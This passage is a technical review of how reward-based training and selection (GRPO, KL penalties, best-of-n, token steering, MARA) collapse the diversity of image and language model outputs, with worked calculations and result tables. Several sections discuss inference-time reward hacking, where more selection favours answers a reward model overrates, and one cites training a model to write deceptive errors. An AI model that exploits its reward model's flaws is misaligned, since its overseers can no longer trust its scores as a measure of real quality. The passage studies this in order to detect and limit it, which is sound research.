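| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
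| D2-Align | HPSv2.1, corrected | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, all four measures got worse for both methods. Flow-GRPO gained the most reward and lost the most variety, including three quarters of its coverage of artistic styles. It also became worse at following instructions. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. Adding CLIP, which rewards images that match the prompt, limited the damage and made the faces slightly more varied than the base model's.

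Twenty human evaluators also noticed the difference when they chose which model best showed the variety that a set of prompts asked for. For tone, they chose FLUX.1 in 26.7% of cases, DanceGRPO in 10.3% and Flow-GRPO in 7.7%.

D2-Align, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, changes the reward. HPSv2.1 favours glossy, over-finished pictures. It compares an embedding of the picture with an embedding of the prompt, and they noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture lowers its score. Instead of choosing such words by hand, D2-Align learns a vector b and replaces the prompt's embedding e with

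e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, rescaled to length 1. In the first stage, the generator stays fixed and b changes so that the fixed generator's own pictures score well. In the second stage, b stays fixed and the generator trains on the corrected score. The first stage probably makes the score kinder to the kinds of picture that the generator already draws, which would explain why training then does less to drive them out.

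In the table, D2-Align and the version of Flow-GRPO with CLIP have the same HPSv2.1 score (0.343) and the same GenEval score (0.636), but D2-Align's images are more varied on all four measures. A given gain in the preference score therefore doesn't always reduce variety by the same amount. D2-Align's correction may not be the only reason for the difference, since D2-Align also trains the generator in a different way and for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO.

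None of the four measures checks whether a portrait shows the ethnicity or gender named in the prompt, so a generator could do well on all four and still have the demographic biases of preference scores.

### Paying for variety during training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give another reason why GRPO reduces a generator's diversity even with a KL penalty. The penalty, like the reward, acts only on pictures that the current model draws. If a kind of picture falls to 1% of the output, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing none of it, in which case neither the reward nor the penalty can help restore it.

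Their method, DRIFT, makes three changes to GRPO:

1. It draws twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which removes pictures with extreme rewards.
2. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding, more in the early steps than in the late ones. This helped during training but had no noticeable effect when added only at generation.
3. It gives each picture a bonus for differing from the rest of its group, with an upper limit so that broken pictures don't earn too much.

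Liu and colleagues present a theorem that the bonus leaves the best possible generator unchanged, but it is hard to see how it can apply here. The bonus in effect measures the variety of the finished pictures, so a generator that alternates between two pictures with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 can have a higher total of reward plus bonus than one that repeats the first. If the theorem did apply, the best generator would still draw a single picture and the bonus would be of little use, so the method most likely works because the bonus changes the goal.

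These results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DreamSim is a network that estimates how similar two pictures look, and the DreamSim column gives the average distance between pictures. Recall is relative to the base model.

| Method | Reward | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
| CADS (no training) | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 83.2 |
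| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 43.7 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 41.4 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 44.9 |

Training with plain GRPO cut the Vendi score by more than half. DRIFT reached a much higher reward with more variety than the other trained models in the table, but its Vendi score was still 43% below the base model's. Its lead in variety is largest on DreamSim, which DRIFT also uses for its training bonus, and small on recall and the Vendi score. With HPSv2 as the reward, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score than DRIFT, 48.7 against 45.9.

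CADS does not steer towards any reward, and its pictures differ more from each other than the base model's do, yet its recall is only 0.66. Recall against a base model falls when pictures change, even if they don't become more alike, so the drop to 0.20 with GRPO exaggerates the loss of variety.

The paper's summary describes diversity gains of 4% to 81% "at matched alignment". The two figures that are easiest to check, 36% for DreamSim and 81% for recall, are averages over the final models, whose rewards differ. This doesn't undermine the result, because DRIFT had the higher reward in those comparisons and its advantage in diversity would probably be larger at equal reward.

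### Scoring the best of a set

A reward can also apply to a set of pictures. Takakura and colleagues list the expected reward of the best of N pictures as one possible objective, and training on such an objective is often called max@K. This objective suits a user who looks at K pictures and keeps one.

If the best kind of picture has a reward of 1.0 and makes up a share p of the output, while all others have a reward of 0.8, the average reward of one picture is 0.8 + 0.2p. This rises with p at a constant rate of 0.2. The expected reward of the best of four pictures is 1 − 0.2 · (1 − p)⁴, which rises at a rate of 0.8 · (1 − p)³. At p = 0.9, that rate is 0.0008, 250 times smaller than the rate for one picture. The best-of-four reward is still highest when all pictures are of the best kind, but it creates almost no pressure to remove the last 10% that are not.

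When a generator is trained on several rewards, varied output can score highest. Suppose a photograph scores 1 for realism and 0 for artistry, a painting scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.6 for both. If training rewards the sum for each picture, the compromise scores highest, at 1.2. If it rewards the best realism plus the best artistry in a set of four pictures, the compromise still scores 1.2, but a generator that draws photographs and paintings equally often averages 2 · (1 − 1/16), or 1.875.

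This protects only the differences the axes describe. If both axes rate a certain group of people slightly lower, that group can still disappear from both the photographs and the paintings. These figures also describe an ideal generator. Real training could fall short of them for the reason Liu and colleagues give, which is that a model can't be rewarded on any axis for a kind of picture it no longer draws.

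### Guidance and training at equal reward

The main experiments in these five papers do not include a fair test of guidance against training. Such a test would use the same base model, prompts and preference score, adjust both methods until they reached the same average score, and then compare the variety of the pictures. Instead, the guidance experiments compare rewards and speed, while the training experiments compare training methods with each other. The DRIFT experiments do include one method that works only during generation, CADS, but it lowered the reward.

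RadAG raised HPSv2 by 0.025 while steering towards PickScore, and Flow-GRPO raised it by 0.057 while training on HPSv2.1 itself. These results can't be usefully compared because the base models and prompts were different, and only the Flow-GRPO experiment measured variety.

Comparisons between training methods show that diversity at a given reward depends on the method. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, plain GRPO and GRPO with a KL penalty reached almost the same PickScore, 0.735 and 0.741 on the rescaled range. The KL version had a higher Vendi score, 39.1 against 36.2, and also scored higher on the other three measures of diversity. DiverseGRPO had both a higher PickScore than either, 0.859, and a higher Vendi score, 42.6.

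The results of annealed importance guidance also suggest that a reward reduces variety less when it acts mostly in the late steps. Both steering and training can apply the reward this way. Takakura and colleagues, for example, steered Stable Diffusion towards PickScore and ImageReward only in the last 40 of 160 steps. Guided pictures may well be more varied than those from a trained model, but unless the two sets have the same average reward, the difference could simply be that the guided pictures moved less far from the base model.

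## Choosing language-model answers by reward as they are generated

Research on text comes slightly closer than image research to a fair comparison of steering and training, because one study used the same reward model both to select finished answers and to train a language model. Selection is also easier to analyse than guidance, and a short calculation shows how quickly a less favoured view can disappear from a model's answers.

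### Best-of-n and its divergence bound

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact distribution of the result. If no two answers have the same reward, the probability of returning answer y is

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats y. The second removes the cases in which all of them fall short of it.

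The divergence from the base model has a simple limit:

KL(best-of-n ‖ base model) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. Many earlier papers treated it as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each possible answer is improbable, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when a few answers dominate. For example, if a model has only two answers and gives each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes.

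Best-of-n can still produce many different long texts. Suppose a base model has a million equally likely answers to a prompt. Dividing a million by exp(divergence) gives the effective number of answers that remain, which is about 530,000 at n = 4 and 160,000 at n = 16. But half of the answers that best-of-16 returns come from the top 4.2% of the reward ranking, and the bound doesn't show which views are common there.

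### A view in 30% of the base model's answers

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a political question express one view and 70% express another, and the reward model scores every answer with the first view slightly lower than any answer with the second. Best-of-n returns an answer with the first view only if all n draws express it. That view's share of returned answers falls to 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, at n = 4 and to about four in a billion at n = 16. If the reward model scored the first view slightly higher instead, its share would rise to 76% at n = 4 and 99.7% at n = 16.

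Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so the size of the reward gap doesn't affect the result. Exponential tilting does depend on the gap. With a gap of 0.01, tilting at λ = 10 lowers the share of lower-reward answers only to 28%, and lowering it to 0.8% would take a λ of about 400.

Real scores also depend on style, length and accuracy, so they are rarely this tidy. Suppose instead that scores for the majority view are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scores for the minority view between 0 and 0.9. A minority answer can then be chosen only if all n draws score below 0.9, which happens with probability 0.93^n. Minority answers make up 0.3/0.93 of the answers scoring below 0.9, so their share of the chosen answers is 0.3 × 0.93^(n−1).

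| Draws n | Upper bound on divergence | Minority share, always scored lower | Minority share, overlapping scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.8% | 24% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.0000004% | 10% |
| 64 | 3.17 | practically 0 | 0.3% |

The bound is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a view has nearly vanished or lost a fifth of its share.

Average reward doesn't help much either. Researchers often report a win rate, which is how often a steered answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base model. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% at n = 4 and 94% at n = 16. They also give an example with three possible answers, which the base model produces 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, from worst to best. In this example, best-of-n and exponential tilting have almost the same trade-off between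 win rate and divergence but produce different distributions. At a divergence of 0.45, both have a win rate of about 72%, but the worst answer makes up 0.8% of outputs with best-of-4 and 4% with tilting by win probability.

### Steering each token

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A program can therefore apply the reward during writing, much as guidance does during the making of an image. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, multiply the probability of each possible next token by

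exp(λ × predicted reward)

and rescale. The predicted reward is the average reward that the base model would earn if it finished the answer from that point.

A separate network, the prefix scorer, makes this prediction. One way to train it is to let the base model finish many answers and teach the network to predict each final reward from the unfinished text. Another is to train the network so that its prediction for an unfinished text matches its average prediction after one more token. If all possible next tokens have the same predicted reward, their probabilities don't change, so steering acts mainly where the choice of token affects the predicted reward.

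A view can be settled in a single token. Suppose a model starts its answer to a yes-or-no question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. All "yes" answers have a reward of 0.8. Half of the "no" answers have a reward of 1.0 and the other half 0.4, so their average is 0.7. Three ways of applying this reward give very different results:

| Method | Share of "no" |
|---|---|
| Base model | 30% |
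| Token-level steering, λ = 10 | 14% |
| Tilting of whole answers, λ = 10 | 61% |
| Best-of-4 | 48% |

Token-level steering compares average rewards at the first word, so it avoids "no" even though the best answers start with it. Tilting and best-of-n score complete answers, so they find the good ones. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole answers. Steepest guidance departs from the reward-tilted distribution of images for the same reason.

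Mudgal and colleagues also propose a compromise, blockwise best-of-K. The program draws K continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and repeats this until the answer is complete. This method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-K with as few as a tenth as many candidates. However, the bound on divergence is multiplied by the number of blocks.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that aim at several rewards at once, judging them by the lowest of these rewards. Blockwise selection with 16-token blocks and K = 4 beat best-of-16, which chose among complete answers of 256 tokens. But 16 blocks at K = 4 allow a divergence from the base model of up to 10.2, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The blockwise answers may have scored higher partly because they moved much farther from the base model.

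Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, dispense with the prefix scorer. For each of the model's most likely next tokens, their program asks an ordinary reward model to score the text so far, and adds the result to the model's own output:

token score = model's output + w × reward

Because the model's output is on a logarithmic scale, drawing tokens in proportion to exp(token score) multiplies their probabilities by exp(w × reward), and w corresponds to λ. The main version always picks the token with the highest score, so it gives the same answer every time for a given prompt. The unsteered method used for comparison does too.

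On a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, ARGS raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by 19.56%. Khanov and colleagues also report greater diversity, by which they mean less repetition within one answer. For sequences of two, three and four words, they calculate the fraction that are distinct within an answer, then multiply the three fractions. A model that gave every user the same well-written paragraph would score well on this measure. When w was too large, answers became less coherent and the reward fell, probably because a token that improves the score of an unfinished text can lead to a worse ending.

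ARGS and best-of-n are still standard comparison methods, for instance in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

### Softening the choice

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, however close the other scores are. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) also draw n answers, but choose one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). A λ of zero gives the base model, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Particle steering applies the same weights to partly generated images.

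In the example where a view has a 30% share and the gap is 0.01, soft best-of-16 at λ = 10 leaves the view with a 28% share, while ordinary best-of-16 reduces it to four in a billion. If the gap or λ is large, the view still disappears under soft best-of-16.

As n grows, the results approach the reward-tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(tilted distribution ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh²(λ/2) / n

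Soft best-of-n needs 14 draws at λ = 2, 367 at λ = 5 and about 55,000 at λ = 10 to guarantee a divergence below 0.1. These are worst-case figures, and a more favourable distribution of rewards needs fewer draws. Still, soft best-of-n approximates exact tilting well mainly when the tilt is mild. With strong steering and few draws, it can't reach the rare, high-scoring answers that exact tilting would favour.

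### When more draws make answers worse

Selecting the highest of many scores also selects for the reward model's errors. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. As n grows, the returned answer becomes more likely to be one the reward model overrates.

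They prove that, as n grows, the true quality of best-of-n answers changes direction at most once. The theorem therefore allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on where the reward model is wrong. The paper nevertheless describes a rise followed by a fall as inevitable.

In one test, they made the reward wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ had a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They then trained small reward models on choices by a larger one, which stood in for human judgement, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs. When quality rose and then fell, the right n or λ kept it at its peak, but when the reward model always conflicted with the larger one, it was best not to steer.

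Finding the peak takes a sample of answers with trustworthy scores. Khalaf and colleagues' program, HedgeTune, uses such a sample to find the point at which more steering stops helping. Stopping there also preserves some variety, though perhaps not much, without lowering quality. By n = 50, the minority view in the earlier example with overlapping scores has already fallen below 1%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how bad the problem can get. They constructed cases in which the shortfall from the best possible reward grows at least in proportion to

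√n × error of the reward model

so that four times as many draws double the minimum loss. They propose a more cautious way of selecting answers, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises as too conservative in practice because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual.

*From Curiosity to Caution* found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked and then declined as n grew. Its remedy is to train a second network to imitate the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the imitation is poor for a new answer, the answer is probably atypical, and the program lowers its reward. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as n increased.

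The remedy could make minority views even rarer in the output, because it penalises atypical answers whether they exploit a flaw in the reward model or express a view that few people hold. Mathematics problems would not reveal this side effect, since each has one right answer.

Softer selection has not solved the problem elsewhere. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to robot control with n = 75. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no setting was best for both safety and task completion. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) found a similar limit for models that refine a whole text at once. Extra guidance steps raised the reward but eventually led to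 reward hacking.

### Supervised training, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The main comparison of diversity under selection and training is still *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023). They first used supervised training to teach a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate human-written summaries of about 120,000 Reddit posts. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 choices between summaries, and used it both for best-of-16 selection among the supervised model's summaries and for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty equivalent to λ = 20.

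GPT-4, used as a judge, ranked the summaries from best-of-16 above those from reinforcement learning, and both above those from supervised training alone. On a second task, instruction following, reinforcement learning did better than best-of-16.

Kirk and colleagues measured per-input and across-input diversity. For per-input diversity, they compared 16 answers to the same prompt and averaged the result over 500 prompts. For across-input diversity, they took one answer per prompt and compared those 500 answers. Their measures were distinct word sequences, mean pairwise embedding distance and contradiction-based diversity. Karouzos and colleagues later applied the same measures at each training stage of the Olmo 3 models.

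For the LLaMA summaries, reinforcement learning greatly reduced per-input diversity on the first two measures but made no meaningful difference to contradictions. The summaries thus became more alike in wording and content without clearly making more compatible claims. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of models, for which they used best-of-64. These are the results for the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

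| Measure | Supervised, per input | Reinforcement learning, per input | Supervised, across inputs | Reinforcement learning, across inputs | Best-of-64, across inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Contradictions | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for distinct word sequences, so the trained model was writing nearly the same summary every time. Here the contradiction score also fell.

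Kirk and colleagues give no per-input figure for best-of-n in the text or tables. Across inputs, best-of-n's diversity was close to that of supervised training, and for the LLaMA model it was similar or slightly higher on the first two measures. They conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the drop in across-input diversity after reinforcement learning, because best-of-16 used the same reward model and showed no drop.

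Variety across inputs does not show that best-of-n also preserves the variety of answers to a single prompt, because summaries of 500 different posts differ simply because the posts do. In the table, reinforcement learning matches supervised training across inputs while producing almost identical answers to each prompt. The divergence bound is a better reason to expect more variety from best-of-n than from reinforcement learning. For equally likely summaries, best-of-64 reduces the effective number by a factor of about 24 at most, which should still leave many if the supervised model can write thousands.

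Kirk and colleagues also varied the penalty, training versions with λ from 100 down to 1. A lower λ should keep the model closer to supervised training and so preserve more variety, but per-input diversity fell as λ was lowered, and the summaries generally got worse. These models can't all have reached the reward-tilted distribution, so its formula doesn't reliably describe the results of this training.

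The comparison has limits as a guide to other tasks. A short summary of one post leaves little room for legitimate disagreement. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity on the instruction task, but they suspect their measures work badly on longer answers. They did not look at which opinions the answers expressed.

### Recent measurements

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 measure diversity in reward-guided text generation, and they seldom measure it across repeated answers to one prompt. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports a small test with Llama-3.1-8B, in which best-of-2 helped repair damage from watermarking, a way of marking text as machine-written. It measures diversity by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words in all the outputs. The ratio rose from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermark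 and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another.

The paper takes this as evidence that selection preserves variety across prompts, which is fair for vocabulary. But choosing between two draws is a very mild form of selection, and the ratio doesn't show whether a view is missing. Best-of-2 could cut a view from 30% to 9% of answers without changing the number of different words.

Image research offers a better design. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts. Mean pairwise embedding distance was 0.122 without selection, 0.117 when CLIP chose the pictures that best matched the prompt, and 0.119 when the generator chose among nine unfinished candidates. Selection therefore reduced the distance by at most 4%. Many different pictures can match a prompt equally well, so this reward allows more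 variety than one that gives higher scores to a particular style or kind of person.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) addresses the loss of diversity at generation time by using two language models to write a single answer, a base model for variety and a trained model for quality. This avoids generating many drafts. The idea resembles annealed importance guidance for images.

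A developer could measure how best-of-n changes the share of answers expressing a particular view without running it at every n. They could draw one large pool of answers, score them, label the view in each and calculate the view's share for any n from the formula F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n. The data that Khalaf and colleagues used already contain 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, so only the view labels would need to be added.

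## Why the reward-training objective itself favours a few answers

In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, reinforcement learning led a language model to write nearly the same summary sixteen times. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of repetition to the training objective. At commonly used settings, the distribution that maximises the usual objective is concentrated on a few answers, so better training would only bring the model closer to it. Poor training, such as too little exploration of other answers, could also explain the result.

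### The ratio between two answers

The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the reward-tilted distribution, g(y) = p(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z. Dividing its value for one answer by its value for another cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log( g(y₁) / g(y₂) ) = log( p(y₁) / p(y₂) ) + λ · ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

The log-ratio at the optimum is therefore the base model's log-ratio plus λ times the reward gap.

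If the base model gives both answers the same probability, only the reward gap matters. At λ = 1,000, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer exp(100), or about 10⁴³, times as likely. A gap of 0.01 makes it 22,000 times as likely, and a gap of 0.001 makes it 2.7 times as likely. At this strength, equally common answers keep comparable shares only if their rewards differ by no more than a few thousandths, and few reward models are likely to be that accurate.

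If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the optimum keeps the base model's ratio at every strength, as in the weekend example with equal rewards. For instance, if the base model writes one correct solution to a mathematics problem fifteen times as often as another, the optimum under rewards that depend only on correctness keeps that ratio.

If a rarer answer y₂ has a higher reward than a more common answer y₁, exactly one strength makes them equally likely:

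λ = log( p(y₁) / p(y₂) ) / ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) )

GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, the other with a reward of 1.0 and a base log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when the reward strength λ is 1.90 / 0.25, or 7.6. The rarer answer's share of their combined probability rises from 13% in the base model to 34% at λ = 5, 65% at λ = 10 and 96% at λ = 20. In a simulation, the preference switched between λ = 6.7 and λ = 10, as the formula predicts. But each pair of answers has its own balancing strength, so no single λ can balance a large set of good answers.

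### Full support and negligible shares

Some researchers regard the KL penalty as a guarantee against collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a language model to write deceptive errors, with a KL penalty. They prove that if the base model gives every output some probability, the optimal model does too, and they conclude that the model can't collapse onto a few outputs.

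The proof is correct, but it only shows that no probability reaches zero. An answer that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another still has a positive probability. In the weekend example, city answers have a share of about one in 130,000 at λ = 50, so someone who asked a thousand times would almost certainly never see one. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest rewards as the penalty weakens.

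### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty, KL(q‖p), averages over the answers of the trained model q. Researchers call this reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

Forward KL averages over the base model's answers and grows without limit as the probability q gives to any of them approaches zero. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", which suggests that switching to a forward penalty would restore the missing answers.

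GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition doesn't carry over to training on a reward. It comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. A model flexible enough to have two peaks can match both with either divergence. The intuition also concerns the distance to the target distribution, whereas the penalty measures the distance to the base model, which the reward pulls the trained model away from. They prove that, for rewards in general, following the gradient of reward minus a forward KL penalty isn't the same as minimising forward KL to any fixed target.

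The optimum with a forward penalty is

q(y) = p(y) / ( λ · (c − r(y)) )

where c is a constant, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again leave the base model's ratios unchanged. In the weekend example, city answers fall from 10% to 0.9% at λ = 50 and to 0.05% at λ = 1,000. With the reverse penalty, their share is already below 0.001% at λ = 50. The forward penalty therefore slows the loss a great deal, because the share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ instead of exponentially, but it doesn't prevent it. The published version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), concludes that both penalties tend to favour a single high-reward region under common settings.

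In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report better results with forward KL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries and measured Pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is right. The training questions came from Bird, a different collection from Spider.

| Model | Pass@16, Bird | Pass@16, Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 93.2 |
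| GRPO without a penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 |

Forward KL preserved more on Spider but had no advantage on Bird, and the trained models all stayed below the original. Li and colleagues apply forward KL only to questions that the original model already answers reliably, and they use no reward on those questions, so their method also differs from adding a forward penalty to a reward. In effect, the model is trained on its own earlier correct answers while it learns from rewards on the harder questions. These findings are evidence that training on those answers helps, but they don't contradict the result about forward penalties.

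### Collapse when the rewards are equal

Equal rewards often fail to preserve the base model's variety among correct answers, although in theory they should. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, and the rest apparently settled on 2. The optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because it keeps the base model's preference for 1.

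One possible cause is that the model can't represent the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and a large λ, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. He then tests a tiny model that writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, which makes nine of the 27 sequences correct. But the model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first digit when choosing the third.

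The model's easiest way to be right is to repeat the same digit. At λ = 5, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of its output, and at λ = 10, 000 alone made up 97%. In the ideal distribution, the other six correct sequences have a combined share of about 49%. The same kind of model can stay closer to the ideal distribution, but it is then wrong more often. The version with the lowest forward KL from that distribution was right only 39% of the time.

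A model that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed under gradient training when λ was large, so limited capacity doesn't fully explain the collapse. A smaller λ may help. Dymetman calculates that if a base model is right 10% of the time, the ideal distribution at λ = 4.4 is right 90% of the time.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the learning process. They consider a model with one adjustable number per answer, trained by small steps that raise the average reward. An answer's advantage a is its reward minus the current average reward. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

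change in log( p₁ / p₂ ) = p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, because the model draws a common answer more often and so reinforces it more often.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The update is 0.12 for the common answer and 0.04 for the rare one. If we follow the equation until wrong answers make up only 1% of the output, the ratio between the correct answers rises from 3 to about 10, although both get the same reward. The reward-tilted distribution would keep the ratio at 3.

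This objective does not always cause collapse, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation. If every answer has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the equation predicts no drift. A KL penalty also pulls the model towards the base model, so their idealised training should eventually settle on the reward-tilted distribution. But when λ is large, this pull is weak, and real training may stop long before it reaches that distribution. Sinha and colleagues' account of how a model can lose variety during training is therefore compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' account of where perfect optimisation would end.

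### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the extra reinforcement of common answers, and without a KL penalty training settles at

share of an answer = its reward / sum of all answers' rewards

The two correct answers in the example would each end at 50%. In practice, the program estimates an answer's probability from how often it appears in the current group. If an answer appears 8 times in a group of 16, the program doubles its reward. If it appears once, the program would multiply its reward by 16, but a lower limit on the estimated probability keeps rare answers from dominating the update.

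Sinha and colleagues tested the method with the language model Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions. They measured the percentage of all valid solutions that the trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

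These gains are large but depend on tuning. With the same lower limit of 0.2, the result for inferring causes fell from 43.9% with groups of 16 to 25.6% with groups of 32.

The method also needs a way to tell when two outputs are the same answer, which is easy for a causal diagram but hard for an essay. Producing answers in proportion to their reward can fill most of the output with mediocre answers when there are many of them. If ten good answers have a reward of 1 and a thousand mediocre ones have 0.1, the good answers make up only 9% of the output. HypoSpace avoids this problem because invalid solutions get zero reward.

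### Making all good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards so that the optimum itself contains all the good answers. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold for what counts as good. In each batch, the program picks an anchor z, the good answer that the base model finds most probable. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, and every good answer y gets

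new reward = r(z) + (1/λ) · log( p(z) / p(y) )

The new reward gives good answers a larger bonus the rarer they are under the base model. The tilted probability of a good answer y is then proportional to p(y) · exp(λ · new reward) = p(z) · exp(λ · r(z)). The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all good answers end up equally likely.

The table applies this to the weekend question, with λ = 10 and a threshold of 0.75. It adds a bad answer, a weekend on the Moon.

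| Answer | Base share | Reward | Share after ordinary training | New reward | Share with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 54% | 1.0 | 83% | 1.000 | 33.3% |
| Mountains | 27% | 0.9 | 15% | 1.069 | 33.3% |
| City | 9% | 0.8 | 1.9% | 1.179 | 33.3% |
| Moon | 10% | 0.2 | 0.005% | 0.200 | 0.002% |

Both shares after training are calculated assuming that training reaches the optimum. The bonuses shrink as λ rises, because with a stronger tilt a smaller difference in reward has the same effect.

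When the task was to choose 1 or 2, many runs with MARA gave the two answers almost equally often and still learned the required format. In a harder test with open-ended questions, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, then drew ten answers to each of a set of new prompts. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the quality of the answers. RLOO is the training method they added MARA to, and the last column estimates how many of the ten answers were really different.

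| Training | Quality | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
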